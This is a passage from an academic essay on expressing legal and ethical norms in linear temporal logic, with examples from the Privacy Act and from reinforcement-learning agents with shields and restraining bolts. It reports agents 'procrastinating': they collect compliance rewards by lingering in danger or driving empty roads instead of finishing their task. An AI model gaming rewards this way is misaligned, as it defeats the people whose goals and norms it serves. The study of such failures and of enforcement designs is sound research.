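Different labels would avoid some of these difficulties. If each state recorded the action that led to it, "sounded the horn" would be an ordinary fact about the state, and an LTL formula could refer to it directly. According to the thesis, labelling actions is an option, but engineers would also have to adapt the learning tools.

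### Duties that follow a violation

Contrary-to-duty obligations cause a different problem. Neufeld and colleagues distinguish full compliance, where a run violates no obligations, from weak compliance, where a run may violate an obligation if it fulfils the further obligation that the violation triggers. They prove that each standard makes one of the two obligations redundant.

In the gentle murder example, a fully compliant run contains no killing, so the duty to kill gently never arises, and dropping it changes nothing. For weak compliance, one can drop the ban on killing instead, because a run complies weakly as long as any killing in it is gentle. A run with only gentle killings breaks the ban but fulfils the duty to kill gently, and a run with no killings fulfils both.

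Weak compliance suits the Privacy Act, where destroying the address compensates for the violation. It is absurd for murder, because an agent could kill as often as it likes and still comply, as long as it kills gently. The thesis therefore separates compensatory cases from "sub-ideal" ones, in which the agent should violate the main duty only when it has no choice.

*Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) tests such duties by starting from the violation. In one example, an agent ought to keep a medicine cabinet full and, if the cabinet is not full, ought to see that an order is placed next. The researchers find the states in which the agent has violated the main duty and check whether the further duty holds from there. In their experiment, they forced the agent to make a particular move and then ran the check. They use a deontic operator, but a model checker could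 also test the content of the further duty with LTL by starting only from those states.

The difficulty is in combining the two duties. One formula divides the runs into two groups, but the gentle murder example needs at least three: no killing, only gentle killing, and the rest. Several formulas can make finer distinctions, as the three for the Privacy Act do, but someone still has to specify which groups are better than others. This is also necessary when every available action breaks some norm, because any correct compliance specification is then false of every run and gives the agent no reason to prefer a small breach to a large one.

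### The Merchant game

Neufeld and colleagues tested their method on a game they designed for the purpose. A merchant crosses a forest to reach a market, collecting wood and ore on the way, and earns rewards for extracting, picking up and delivering goods. Bandits attack in certain areas. The merchant can fight them, hand over its goods, or try to escape, though escape always fails in the version they used. The merchant is not allowed to leave a cell and return to it in the next move.

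They compared the LTL formulas with a normative supervisor, a program that two of them and Neufeld had developed with Governatori. The supervisor runs SPINdle in every state as the agent acts and removes the actions that would break a norm. If every action would break one, it leaves those that violate the norms least. The shielding tool was not yet ready, so the researchers chose by hand the best paths that the formulas allowed. The experiment therefore shows which behaviour the formulas permit and reward, but not whether an agent would learn it.

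In the first set of norms, the merchant must be environmentally friendly. Deforestation counts as unfriendly, and picking up wood counts as deforestation, but a merchant with no wood may pick up one piece. The algorithm produces a formula equivalent to

G((at wood ∧ has wood) → X ¬collected),

where "collected" is true just after the merchant has picked something up. The best path under this formula matched the supervisor's, and the merchant arrived with one piece of wood. It still cut down a second tree, because cutting earned a small reward and no norm forbade it.

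A stricter version also counts cutting down trees as deforestation, and adds that a merchant who may pick up wood may also cut it. One permission then depends on another, as in Section 3 of the Privacy Act. The path again matched the supervisor's, with the merchant taking wood from one tree and leaving the other standing. Governatori's four formulas failed on this structure, but it wasn't a problem here because the prover had handled the permissions before anyone wrote a formula.

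The formula contained a different mistake. It describes cutting down a tree as being at a tree and then, in the next state, at a piece of wood. If the merchant already has some wood and walks from a tree to a neighbouring cell where wood is lying on the ground, the formula counts this as cutting down a tree and excludes the move. The forest in the experiment had no such cell, so the results did not reveal the mistake.

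The second set of norms describes a pacifist merchant, which should stay out of dangerous areas but should negotiate if it is in one. Unloading its goods counts as negotiating. On this map, the merchant has to pass through one dangerous area to get anywhere, and can choose whether to enter another, more rewarding one.

| Method | What the merchant does |
|---|---|
| Formula for full compliance | Cannot get away from the area around its home |
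| Formula for weak compliance | Goes through both dangerous areas |
| Normative supervisor | Achieves the intended behaviour: it negotiates when it cannot avoid danger and otherwise takes the safe route |

Neufeld and colleagues hope to combine the two standards, so that an agent aims at full compliance where possible and falls back on weak compliance elsewhere. Ranking the two formulas for the whole journey would not be enough. No journey to the market is fully compliant, so the merchant would fall back on weak compliance from the start and again visit both areas. The ranking would need an intermediate formula, true if the merchant enters danger no more than once:

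G(danger → (danger W G ¬danger)).

After entering a dangerous area, the merchant must either stay there or leave danger for good. This allows only one visit to danger, and LTL can also express a limit of two visits or any other fixed number. Alternatively, the merchant could return to full compliance as soon as it has left the area it could not avoid. Either repair keeps the LTL formulas and adds a ranking that is not an LTL formula.

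### Where the reasoning takes place

In the successful cases, the prover determines which bans apply, which exceptions defeat them and what counts as deforestation. The LTL formula contains only the results. The merchant's formulas refer to wood and trees but not to the duty to be environmentally friendly, so a reader cannot tell from them why the merchant must leave a tree alone. Neufeld counts this loss of transparency as a disadvantage of the approach.

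Engineers can also choose when to run the prover. The supervisor runs it while the agent acts, which keeps the reasons available but slows the agent down. It stops the agent only when the next action would break a norm, so it does not help the agent plan a route that avoids later violations. In Neufeld's 2022 design, the prover judges actions during training, and the agent receives a penalty for each violation. Alcaraz's *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) similarly separates reasoning about norms from learning. A symbolic reasoner weighs arguments from different stakeholders to determine whether a norm applies in the given context, and reinforcement learning adapts the agent's behaviour to the result.

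Governatori is therefore right that someone or something has to reason about the norms before there is a correct formula. But the formula is still useful, because once an engineer has it, a model checker can test many processes against it without any further reasoning about the norms. This works as long as the norms stay the same. If the legislature allowed hospitals to collect medical information without a court order, G(C ∨ (¬A ∧ ¬D)) would be out of date, and the engineer would have to add the exception to the rules and run the prover again.

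## What can be added so that a formula says a run is wrong

A compliance specification such as G(¬C → ¬A) is false of a run where the company collects personal information (A) without a court order (C), but it contains no term for "violation". To supply one, some logicians add a new basic fact to ordinary temporal logic, while others add an operator or change which conclusions follow from a set of rules.

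### A proposition for violations

In the 1950s, the logician Alan Ross Anderson showed how to define obligation using one extra proposition, V, which means that a violation has occurred. By his definition, p is obligatory if V is true in every possible situation where p is false:

O p = □(¬p → V).

The symbol □ means "in every possible situation". Anderson also assumed that V is false in at least one possible situation. This rules out having both a duty to do p and a duty not to do it, because V would then be true in every possible situation. But someone can have a duty to do p and fail to do it, since this makes V true without causing a contradiction.

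LTL has no □, because each formula is about a single run. The closest formula for the privacy rule is

G((A ∧ ¬C) → V).

This would not work as a definition of "forbidden". If the company never sends birthday cards, G(card → V) is true of its run, and sending birthday cards would count as forbidden. The formula is more useful as a rule that fixes when V is true on every run of the system. It then needs a two-way arrow, since the one-way version allows V to be true on days when nobody has done anything wrong:

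G(V ↔ (A ∧ ¬C)).

With this rule in place, F V is true of exactly the runs that violate the ban.

A translator can also add labels for the bans themselves. Let "banA" mean that the Privacy Act currently forbids the company to collect personal information, and "banD" that it forbids the company to collect medical information (D). Four rules then represent the two bans and their violations:

- G(banA ↔ ¬C);
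- G(banD ↔ banA);
- G(V1 ↔ (banA ∧ A));
- G(V2 ↔ (banD ∧ D)).

Suppose the company has no court order, collects an address and a blood test result on Tuesday, and destroys the address unread on Wednesday (B).

| | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| banA, banD | True | True | True |
| V1, V2 | False | True | False |

The bans stay in force even while the company is breaking them. The second rule follows Section 3 of the Act. Unlike the condition in Governatori's formula for that section, banA depends only on the court order. The compensation rule becomes G(V1 → F B). No such rule applies to V2, so destroying the address does not excuse the blood test.

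This is ordinary LTL with extra labels. Replacing each label in G(V1 → F B) ∧ G ¬V2 with its definition gives the two conditions that Alechina and colleagues wrote by hand. The labels therefore let a formula refer to a ban or a violation without making LTL more expressive, and a model checker can compute them from the other facts in each state.

The drawback is that each definition has to be complete, so adding an exception for hospitals would mean finding and rewriting the definition of banD.

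### Steps that the law marks as illegal

Another approach applies the law to the steps between states. Ågotnes, van der Hoek and colleagues introduce Normative Temporal Logic, a variant of the branching-time logic CTL, in *On the Logic of Normative Systems*. CTL formulas describe what happens on all continuations from a state, or on at least one. In the normative version, a set of norms n marks some steps as illegal, and a run is legal if it contains no such step. O_n φ is true in a state if φ is true of every legal run from there, and P_n φ if φ is true of at least one.

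For the privacy rule, one marks every step into a state where the company collects personal information without an order. The following formula is then true in every state:

O_n X ¬(A ∧ ¬C).

The marked steps remain possible, so the logic can express that a company is able to do something it is not permitted to do. In the three-state example from the start, a company without an order can stay in s0, where it has collected nothing, or move to s1, where it collects an address. At s0, the CTL formula EX A is true because the company can collect next, but P_n X A is false because no legal run begins with that step.

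In *Robust normative systems and a logic of norm compliance*, Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge start from the observation that in any real system some members of the population may not comply. This observation is close to the first premise of the argument against LTL, and it is compatible with marking steps.

It is harder to use marked steps to condemn a run that has already happened. On Tuesday the company is in s1, and every legal run from s1 begins with the collection that is taking place. O_n G ¬A is therefore false on Tuesday, for the same reason that G ¬A is. The wrong lies in the step from Monday to Tuesday, so the formula for it has to be true on Monday:

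O_n X ¬A ∧ X A.

The second half is about what the company actually does next. CTL cannot express this because it requires "all" or "some" before every temporal operator. Expressing it would require a richer logic such as CTL*, or an extra fact in each state meaning "the last step was illegal", which would serve the same purpose as Anderson's V.

The new operators O_n and P_n take little computation to check once someone has marked the illegal steps. A program can delete those steps and apply an ordinary CTL algorithm to the rest, provided that every state still has a legal next step. That algorithm runs in time proportional to the size of the system multiplied by the length of the formula.

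The idea of selecting among possible futures is older than the use of LTL for programs, which began with a 1977 paper by Amir Pnueli. Thomason published his theory in *Deontic Logic as Founded on Tense Logic* (1981), but first presented it at a conference in December 1970. Governatori cites the published paper as an example of the earlier debate among philosophers. Tense logic deals with statements about what was or will be the case. Thomason pictures time as branching towards the future, and counts a statement as obligatory at a moment if it is true on all the best futures still open then. If O means "it is obligatory that", the privacy rule becomes O G(¬C → ¬A).

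New duties can arise because the best futures can change. After the illegal collection on Tuesday, the best remaining futures may be those in which the company destroys the address, so the company then has a duty to destroy it. But because all futures open on Tuesday share what is happening that day, this definition also makes "the company is collecting an address" obligatory while the company is breaking the law. As with marked steps, a formula can identify the violation only when it is evaluated on Monday.

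### Provisions that refer to one another

*Checking Traces for Regulatory Conformance* (Dinesh, Joshi and colleagues, 2008) extends LTL to check American blood banks' records against Food and Drug Administration rules. One provision requires a bank to test every donation for hepatitis B, except as another provision specifies. The other exempts donations of source plasma, a component of blood. A translator could merge the two into "test every donation that is not source plasma". But in the full regulation the first provision has six exceptions, which other statements qualify further, and a merged rule can be exponentially longer than the original text.

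Dinesh and colleagues therefore keep the provisions separate. Each provision has a number, a letter that marks it as an obligation (o) or a permission (p), a condition and a content. A run conforms to an obligation if, at every moment when the condition is true, the content is true as well. Every run conforms to every permission. Permissions matter only because obligations can refer to them, by means of a new predicate "by". The formula by₂(φ) is true at a moment if φ follows logically from what provision 2 yields at that moment. Leaving out the variables for individual records, one can write the two bans and the exception in the Privacy Act like this:

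- 1.o: ¬by₂(A) ⇝ ¬A
- 2.p: C ⇝ A
- 3.o: ¬by₂(A) ⇝ ¬D

At each moment, the software records the content of every provision whose condition is true. On Tuesday there is no court order, so it records nothing for provision 2, and by₂(A) is false even though the company is collecting personal information. Provision 1 therefore requires ¬A and provision 3 requires ¬D, and the company has broken both provisions.

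A provision's content stays on record when someone breaks it. That makes it possible to write the compensation rule in the form that Governatori wanted:

4.o: by₁(¬A) ∧ A ⇝ F B.

The condition means that provision 1 forbids collection and the company collects anyway. Unlike G ¬A ∧ A, it can be true. But Dinesh and colleagues count a run as conforming only if it fulfils every obligation, so a run in which the company collects an address and then destroys it still doesn't conform, because the company broke provision 1. Treating compensation as a defence would require a second, weaker standard of conformance.

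Evaluating the "by" predicate means testing whether one formula follows from others. In LTL with "until", this test is PSPACE-complete, which means that the memory it needs grows at most polynomially with the size of the formulas, but the time can grow exponentially. No algorithm can decide in every case whether a formula of the extended language is always true. A program can still check a recorded run, because each test involves only ordinary LTL formulas. Circular references can leave a provision without a stable truth value, as when it requires something exactly when it does not require it, so the checker uses "undetermined" as a third value.

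In their study of the regulation, Dinesh and colleagues found that they could avoid the tests during checking by replacing each reference with the condition of the provision it refers to. In the Privacy Act, by₂(A) becomes C, and provision 1 becomes G(¬C → ¬A). This is the compliance specification again, but derived by a program from two separate provisions. With 12 provisions, the preparation took 26 seconds. Checking 100 donations then took 12 seconds, and checking 10,000 took 1,042 seconds. These were artificial records of a single state, so the experiment tested large databases but not long histories.

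### Chains of obligations

Governatori, in *A Short Introduction to the Regorous Compliance by Design Methodology*, describes a rule language called FCL that dispenses with temporal operators. It combines defeasible rules with a logic of violations. Each rule has conditions on the left and a legal effect on the right. With OM for a maintenance obligation, OA for an achievement obligation and P for a permission, the Privacy Act becomes:

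- r1: ⇒ [OM] ¬A ⊗ [OA] B
- r2: C ⇒ [P] A, which overrides r1
- r3: ⇒ [OM] ¬D
- r4: [P] A ⇒ [P] D, which overrides r3

The right-hand side of r1 is a reparation chain. Under it, the company is obliged not to collect personal information. If the company violates this obligation, it must destroy the information, which compensates for the violation. A chain can have more links, such as a fine if the company does not destroy the information.

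FCL has four kinds of achievement obligation, depending on whether people can fulfil them in advance and whether they persist after the deadline. The duty in r1 cannot be fulfilled in advance, since a company cannot destroy information before collecting it, and it does not persist after the deadline, since destroying the information after reading it is no defence.

The compensation operator that Governatori added to LTL uses the same symbol, but it only lists two acceptable courses of events. In FCL, a prover derives the obligations one by one. On Tuesday no rule permits the company to collect personal information, so both bans are in force and the company violates both. Because it violated the first ban, the company must destroy the information, which it does on Wednesday. Nothing compensates for violating the second ban, r3, so the run does not comply, as the lawyers said.

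Regorous, a compliance checker that Governatori helped to develop, applies such rules to business processes. It generates the runs of a process, going round each loop once, and takes the facts that hold after each task from the user's notes on the process model. The prover SPINdle evaluates the rules. A run complies if the company fulfils every obligation or compensates for violating it. If a process fails, Regorous reports which tasks, rules and obligations are responsible. A counterexample to an LTL formula shows the run, but it identifies the legal rule only if someone has recorded which formula came from which rule.

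FCL adds a new kind of inference, and checking compliance with it can be very slow in the worst case. Deciding whether at least one run of a process complies is NP-complete, and deciding whether all of them do is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast for every process. Governatori reports successful pilot projects in banking, insurance, telecommunications and building, and suggests that the theoretical limits have little effect in practice. The paper gives no running times to support this.

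In a chain of obligations, fulfilling a later obligation counts as making up for violating the one before it. Killing gently does not make up for killing, so the gentle murderer's duty to kill gently needs a separate rule.

### Duties that survive their violation

DeoTEL, the logic that Soldà and colleagues proposed in 2025, keeps the temporal operators and adds O for obligation. It has two kinds of negation. "∼A" means that A is false, whereas "not A" means only that there is no evidence for A. The privacy rule takes two formulas:

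- G(not P A → O ∼A);
- G(C → P A).

DeoTEL is based on a relative of LTL that rejects any model containing facts that the formulas do not support. On a day without a court order, nothing supports P A, so the ban follows. If the legislature exempts the police, a translator only has to add G(police → P A), and the ban no longer follows for the police. A logic is non-monotonic if adding a formula can remove a conclusion. LTL is monotonic, so the definition of banA had to be rewritten for each new exception.

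DeoTEL defines a violation of the ban on A as O ∼A ∧ A, as standard deontic logic does, but it treats conflicts differently. An agent can be obliged both to kill and not to kill at the same moment, but only if the facts already settle whether it kills, so that it has violated one of the two obligations. The gentle murderer's duties can therefore coexist once the killing has happened.

Soldà and colleagues handle lasting duties with a repeater, an extra basic fact that carries an obligation from one state to the next until a stopping condition is met or another rule cancels it. In their main example, a person who tests positive for a disease must stay in quarantine until a negative test. Suppose she tests positive on Monday, goes out on Tuesday and Thursday, and tests negative on Friday. The repeater yields an obligation to be in quarantine on each day from Monday to Friday, so her two outings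 count as two violations. The LTL formula G(positive → (quarantine W negative)) is false of this run, but it would also be false if she had gone out only once.

A simpler design would apply O to a whole temporal formula, such as "pay before the end of January". Soldà and colleagues reject this because paying by the end of January implies paying by the end of February, March and so on. A single payment would then fulfil many duties that nobody had imposed, and it would be impossible to count the duties someone had fulfilled or violated.

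DeoTEL's obligation operator is awkward too, because it makes an obligation to do p or q equivalent to either an obligation to do p or an obligation to do q. This avoids a well-known paradox in which a duty to post a letter implies a duty to post it or burn it. But a safety rule can require a worker to repair a machine or switch it off, and leave the choice to the worker, without requiring either one in particular.

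Soldà and colleagues show that a program can replace each formula "O p" with a new basic fact, as long as it adds a constraint for conflicting duties. DeoTEL therefore mainly adds non-monotonic inference to LTL, rather than a new operator. This inference is computationally demanding. Deciding whether a set of DeoTEL formulas has a model is EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory required can grow exponentially.

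For a restricted class of formulas, which covers all the examples in the paper, the problem is only PSPACE-complete, and a program can translate the formulas into LTL without making them much longer. The translation assumes that a fact is true only if one of the rules for it applies. In the privacy case, this means that P A is true exactly when C is true, and O ∼A is true exactly when P A is not. Together these give G(banA ↔ ¬C), the rule for the label in plain LTL. DeoTEL had not yet been implemented, but the translation makes existing solvers usable.

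### Whether a violation label is only another fact

A critic can object that V is a basic fact like A, so a formula that contains it still only describes behaviour. Suppose a lamp in the company's office is lit exactly when someone collects personal information without an order. The formula G(lamp ↔ (A ∧ ¬C)) has the same form as the definition of V, and nobody would call it a norm.

One reply is that V gets its meaning from the rule that introduces it. People can see that the lamp's bulb has failed and that the formula about it is therefore false, but they cannot observe V this way. The company's event log does not record V, and a checker can determine whether it is true only by applying the rule, which comes from the Act. However, a definition alone does not make a term normative. For example, "wet week" can be defined as a week in which it rains at least once, but that does not make a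 wet week wrong. The rule for V has to state what the law forbids, and whether it does depends on its source.

Another reply appeals to the consequences of a violation, such as a duty to pay, but these are not sufficient either. Suppose a driver owes a fee of 20 euros for parking in one street and a fine of 20 euros for parking in another. G(parked → F paid) is the right formula for both streets, but only parking in the second is wrong. FCL can represent the difference by writing the fee as parked ⇒ [OA] paid and the fine as ⇒ [OM] ¬parked ⊗ [OA] paid. LTL can represent it too, if a translator adds G(V ↔ parked) for the second street and not for the first. V therefore adds information that is not in the facts about parking and paying.

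A label can also acquire a normative role from the way a system uses it. *Verifying Compliance of Business Processes with Temporal Answer Sets*, by D’Aprile, Giordano and colleagues, models an investment firm that must send clients a copy of the contract after they sign an order. Signing creates a "commitment", a label in the firm's state. The same language contains rules that make a task impossible, such as sending a contract for an order that the firm has not confirmed, so no run breaks them. A run can leave a commitment unfulfilled, however, and a process complies only if none of its runs does. This definition of compliance distinguishes commitments from ordinary facts, and would do so whatever they were called.

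The critic can answer that people added this definition to the logic, and that V itself is still a fact. That is true, but it applies equally to the obligation operator in DeoTEL, which a program can replace with a basic fact. What the law requires of the company determines whether V and O ∼A are true, and what the company does determines whether A is true.

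## Preventing and punishing violations

Recording a violation (V) does not by itself make a company change its behaviour, so another possible reply to the argument is that a formula becomes a norm when somebody enforces it. A regulator can fine a company that makes G(¬C → ¬A) false by collecting personal information (A) without a court order (C), whereas nobody is punished when rain makes a forecast of dry weather false.

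Enforcement can take the form of regimentation or sanctions. Regimentation makes violations impossible, as when a railway prevents fare dodging by installing barriers that nobody can pass without a ticket. If the railway instead leaves the platforms open and has inspectors fine passengers who have no ticket, the fine is a sanction, a consequence attached to a violation that remains possible.

### Deleting a run and marking it

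Alechina, Dastani and Logan, in *Reasoning about Normative Update* (2013), model both forms of enforcement. They start with a transition system that contains only physical facts and then add norms to it. Each norm has a condition that triggers it, an obligation or prohibition, a deadline and a sanction. For the rule about emailed complaints, the condition is "complaint", the obligation is to bring about "acknowledged", the deadline is "late" (true when the time for replying has passed), and the sanction is "fine".

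Once triggered, the norm stays in force until the supplier obeys or violates it. To define violation, Alechina and colleagues use operators that look backwards. φ S ψ ("since") is true if ψ was true at some moment up to now and φ has been true at every moment after that. Y φ means that φ was true one step ago. The supplier violates the rule in any state where this formula is true:

late ∧ ¬acknowledged ∧ (complaint ∨ Y((¬acknowledged ∧ ¬late) S (complaint ∧ ¬acknowledged ∧ ¬late))).

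The published version omits the Y, so its "since" part requires "not late" at the same moment that the formula requires "late". With the Y, the formula works as intended. If a complaint arrives on Monday, the deadline passes on Wednesday and a clerk replies on Thursday, the formula is true only on Wednesday.

Adding the norm to the system makes "fine" true in exactly the states that violate the norm. Alechina and colleagues call this a normative update. They keep the norms separate from the physical system partly because norms usually change more often than the system does, and because a designer can then compare the effects of different norms on the same system.

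A special sanction, san⊥, marks regimented norms, and the update deletes every run that contains san⊥. In the privacy case, the condition is ¬C, the prohibition is on A, and the deadline is C because a court order ends the ban, so the definition of a violation reduces to A ∧ ¬C. Suppose a company that never has a court order can stay in s0, where it has collected nothing, or move to s1, where it collects an address. If the sanction is a fine, the run through s1 remains and carries the label "fine" on Tuesday. If the sanction is san⊥, only the run where the company stays in s0 forever remains.

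Regimentation therefore makes the third premise of the argument true by design. The formula G(¬C → ¬A) is now part of the system's description, which no longer distinguishes what the company must not do from what it cannot do. The argument is right about this case, but the case is no reason to prefer a language with an operator for "ought", because regimentation would delete the same run whatever language the designer had used to state the ban.

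After an update with a fine, the company can still follow a run on which the formula is false. Alechina and colleagues add an operator E≤Z, meaning "there is a continuation with sanctions of at most Z". For the company without an order, E≤0 F A is false and E≤fine F A is true, so the company can collect an address only if it incurs a fine. A model checker can verify such properties, although the problem is PSPACE-complete.

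### Guards

To prevent violating runs in practice, a controller has to decide at each step what to allow next, and deleting those runs from a model does not show how to do this. Alechina, Bulling and colleagues (2015) study such controllers, which they call guards, in *Practical Run-Time Norm Enforcement with Bounded Lookahead*. A guard takes the history so far and returns the set of allowed next states. They state the norms as LTL formulas and remark that a norm defined this way "has a descriptive flavour", because it specifies which runs are good.

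A guard enforces a norm if every run it allows satisfies the formula and it never leaves the system without a next step. The enforcement is perfect if the guard also allows every run that satisfies the formula. Bans are well suited to perfect enforcement. Alechina and colleagues show that a guard that looks far enough ahead can perfectly enforce any norm built with G and X.

A guard has to look ahead because it may need to block an action that is harmless in itself. Suppose a company can either open an account for a customer or turn her away, and opening an account starts software that automatically records her address two steps later. If recording the address is illegal, the guard has to look three steps ahead and prevent the company from opening the account, although no law forbids opening accounts. If it looked less far ahead, it would let the company open the account and later have no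 permissible next step to offer. A designer can avoid the need to look so far ahead by listing in advance all the states from which a violation is inevitable. The guard then only has to check whether the next state is on the list.

Obligations without a deadline are harder to enforce. Suppose that each day a clerk can either answer a complaint or leave it in a tray, and the norm is F answered. However long the complaint has waited, the clerk can leave it one more day, then answer it, and still comply. A guard that allows every compliant run must therefore always allow one more day, which means it also allows the clerk never to answer. No guard can enforce this norm perfectly. A guard could make the clerk answer by Friday, for instance, but this would impose a deadline that the norm doesn't contain.

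Alechina and colleagues claim that a standard guard with a suitable fixed view will enforce such norms, though not perfectly. The guard allows a step if the clerk could still satisfy the norm within that view. Under their definitions, enforcement can fail because the view moves forward with the clerk. Suppose the clerk must draft an answer before sending it and can leave the draft unsent for any length of time. Getting an answer from the tray to sent takes two steps, so the guard has to look two steps ahead. But once there is a draft, sending it takes only one step. Each day the guard lets the clerk wait, because sending the answer the next day is still within view. A guard that required the quickest route would not have this fault.

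Once a history has no compliant continuation, nothing a guard allows or blocks can make the norm's formula true. This happens when a company collects an address without an order, because G(¬C → ¬A) is false of every run that begins that way. The Privacy Act still forbids a second collection, but the guard could prevent one only by starting afresh, with Tuesday's violation left out.

### Stopping to avoid a violation

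An agent can also restrict its own actions. *A Semantic Framework for Socially Adaptive Agents* (van Riemsdijk, Dennis and colleagues, 2015) describes software agents that adapt their behaviour to norms they first encounter after deployment. Once an agent has decided to comply, it takes the step it would have taken anyway if that step complies with the norms. Otherwise it looks for another step that does, and stops if there is none.

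Their main example is a robot in a care home. The patient's family want the robot to leave the room immediately when they come in, and the doctor wants it to hold a device immediately when asked. In LTL, the two norms are:

- G(family → X leave);
- G(request → X hold).

One day the family come in just as the doctor makes a request. The robot can't do both things, so it stops.

van Riemsdijk and colleagues call an agent weakly compliant if all its steps satisfy the norms, with stopping left out of account. This differs from weak compliance with the Privacy Act, where destroying the address makes good the violation. The robot is weakly compliant, but it has neither left nor held the device, and the family and the doctor would both say that it had broken their rule. Strong compliance counts every step, including stopping, and the robot fails that test. In this framework an agent stops only when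 no available step complies, so stopping always breaks a norm.

An agent that waits does nothing for one step but keeps track of what it still has to do, and its inaction may be what the norms require. If every norm merely forbids some action in the next step, any agent can comply strongly, because it can always wait.

An agent complies strongly if and only if none of its runs reaches a state of conflict. A conflict arises if the norms require an action that the agent cannot perform, require and forbid the same action, or require two actions at once. The agents examine only the current state, so they can reach a conflict that a guard looking further ahead would have avoided.

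The robot breaks both norms, and both remain in force. The argument against LTL starts from this situation. Yet van Riemsdijk and colleagues state the norms in LTL, without an operator for obligation, and their definition of strong compliance correctly identifies the violation. Their definition of weak compliance misses the violation, but only because it exempts the step at which the violation occurs.

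### Shields and rewards

A guard needs a model of the system to enforce a rule. Agents that learn by trial and error often have no such model, and they have to break a rule at least once to learn that doing so is penalised. A shield placed between the agent and its environment prevents this. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer et al., 2024) distinguishes shields that limit the agent's choices beforehand from shields that replace an unsafe action with a safe one after the agent has chosen.

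A shield is a form of regimentation and needs information, just as a guard does. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), which develops the method for temporal-logic formulas, acknowledges that someone must supply an approximate model of which actions are unsafe in which states. The shield also improved the agent's learning in most of the paper's experiments. The method was designed for safety, where the aim is to prevent all violations. Neufeld considers LTL ideal for straightforward constraints of that kind but less suitable for legal and ethical norms.

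A restraining bolt, named after a device that keeps droids obedient in *Star Wars*, leaves the agent free to violate the formula. In *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2018) imagine an authority that imposes formulas for finite runs, in LTLf or LDLf, on a learning agent. The authority can describe the world in different terms from the agent. The agent receives a reward for satisfying each formula in addition to the rewards for its own task, so it learns to conform as far as it can while still pursuing its goal.

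Rewarding compliance with a conditional norm can give an agent a reason to neglect its task. For example, drivers must stop at a pedestrian crossing if people are waiting. AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025) points out that a car complies with this rule whenever nobody is at the crossing. A car rewarded for compliance could therefore collect the reward indefinitely by driving around on empty roads and never reaching its destination.

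Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (2024), observed this behaviour in their experiments and call it procrastination. They illustrate it with a small version of the Merchant game. The merchant earns 50 points for each resource it extracts and 100 for each one it delivers. Extracting wood is forbidden, and the merchant receives a reward r for every step in which it does not break this ban. Rewards lose a tenth of their value with each step of delay. The merchant has three plans to choose from:

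- extract only ore, and deliver it;
- extract both ore and wood, and deliver them;
- stay in a dangerous area, where it makes 15 futile attempts to escape and then loses 50 points.

Extracting wood brings 50 points immediately and 100 points six steps later. The lawful plan is better only if r exceeds 50 + 100 × 0.9⁶, or about 103.1. But staying in the dangerous area keeps the game going longer and so earns r more often. The lawful plan is better than staying there only if r is below 60.0, so no value of r satisfies both conditions.

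The calculation assumes that the merchant loses the reward for only one step when it extracts wood. Under the paper's definition of a restraining bolt, the merchant would lose r for the rest of the journey, because a formula that begins with G stays false after the first violation. Any r between about 22 and 60 would then make the lawful plan the best of the three. But after the first violation, the bolt would give the merchant no reason to spare a second tree. And if the first tree stood just before the market, the merchant would have almost no rewards left to lose, so again no value of r would make the lawful plan the best.

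### Penalties for violations

Neufeld and colleagues therefore penalise violations instead of rewarding compliance. In the example, any penalty above 103.1 makes the lawful plan the best of the three. The penalty has no upper limit, because the merchant no longer gains anything by staying in danger. Their new device, which they call a normative restraining bolt, pairs each penalty with a violation specification, a formula true of exactly the runs in which someone violates the norm. This follows Anderson's idea of defining obligation through violation.

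They obtain the violation specifications by negating compliance specifications. Let β be the condition that triggers the obligation, α its content and δ its deadline. The examples come from the telecommunications code:

| Obligation | Violation specification | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Punctual | F(β ∧ ¬α) | F(call ∧ ¬acknowledged) |
| Maintenance | F(β ∧ (¬δ U ¬α)) | F(dispute ∧ (¬resolved U credit-action)) |
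| Achievement | F(β ∧ (¬α U δ)) | F(email ∧ (¬acknowledged U late)) |

The last example is true if an email arrives and the deadline passes before anyone acknowledges it. If no email arrives, there is no violation, and nobody earns a reward.

Permissions work by cancelling penalties. In one experiment, the merchant lost 100 points for extracting wood but gained 100 if it had no wood at the time, so the first piece carried no net penalty. It learned to take exactly one piece. For the Privacy Act, a penalty for A and an equal reward for A ∧ C would likewise cancel out when C holds.

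Each specification begins with F, so it stays true once a violation has occurred, just as a monitor's verdict of permanent violation is final. Without a reset, the agent would be penalised at every later step, whatever it did, and would gain nothing by returning to compliance. Neufeld and colleagues therefore handle repeated violations by resetting the automaton that reads the run. The automaton returns to its initial position after the agent violates a punctual or achievement obligation, but goes back only one position after a maintenance obligation is violated, because that obligation is still in force.

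Suppose a customer disputes a bill on Monday, and the supplier takes credit action on both Tuesday and Wednesday. After Tuesday's violation, the automaton returns to the state where a dispute is open, so Wednesday's action incurs a second penalty. Under the normative update of 2013, the supplier would receive only one sanction if "dispute" were true only on Monday, because a violation ends the norm until its condition triggers it again.

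The reset for achievement obligations is less satisfactory. After a missed deadline, the automaton behaves as though no email had arrived, but the supplier still has to acknowledge the complaint. A designer would have to add another norm for that.

In the Merchant game, the pacifist merchant behaved as intended under penalties with resets, which it had not done under either compliance specification. Neufeld and colleagues set penalties of 5 for being in danger and 120 for failing to unload during an attack, and required the merchant to keep moving towards the market. It passed through the unavoidable first dangerous area, unloaded there and then went around the second. Without the resets, it would not have avoided the second area, since it would have incurred the penalty either way.

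They chose these penalties by trial and error. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (2025), instead treat each norm as a separate objective. AIhub reports that they can then calculate penalties that enforce a given ranking of the norms. However, the calculation took up to 256 gigabytes of memory for two norms in a small environment.

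### The Pac-Man experiments

In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (2026), Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler tested normative restraining bolts in a larger environment, the video game Pac-Man. The player moves through a maze of 5 by 18 cells and eats 55 food pellets, each worth 10 points. The player earns 500 points for clearing the maze and loses 500 if caught by one of the two ghosts. After eating one of two special pellets, the player can eat the ghosts for a short time, earning 200 points for each. The player loses one point with every step, and the highest possible score is 1,795.

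The researchers combined four norms in various ways:

- **Vegan:** eat no ghosts.
- **Blue exception:** the player may eat the blue ghost.
- **Hungry:** eat a ghost before reaching a score of 100.
- **Stop:** after eating a ghost, give up a turn.

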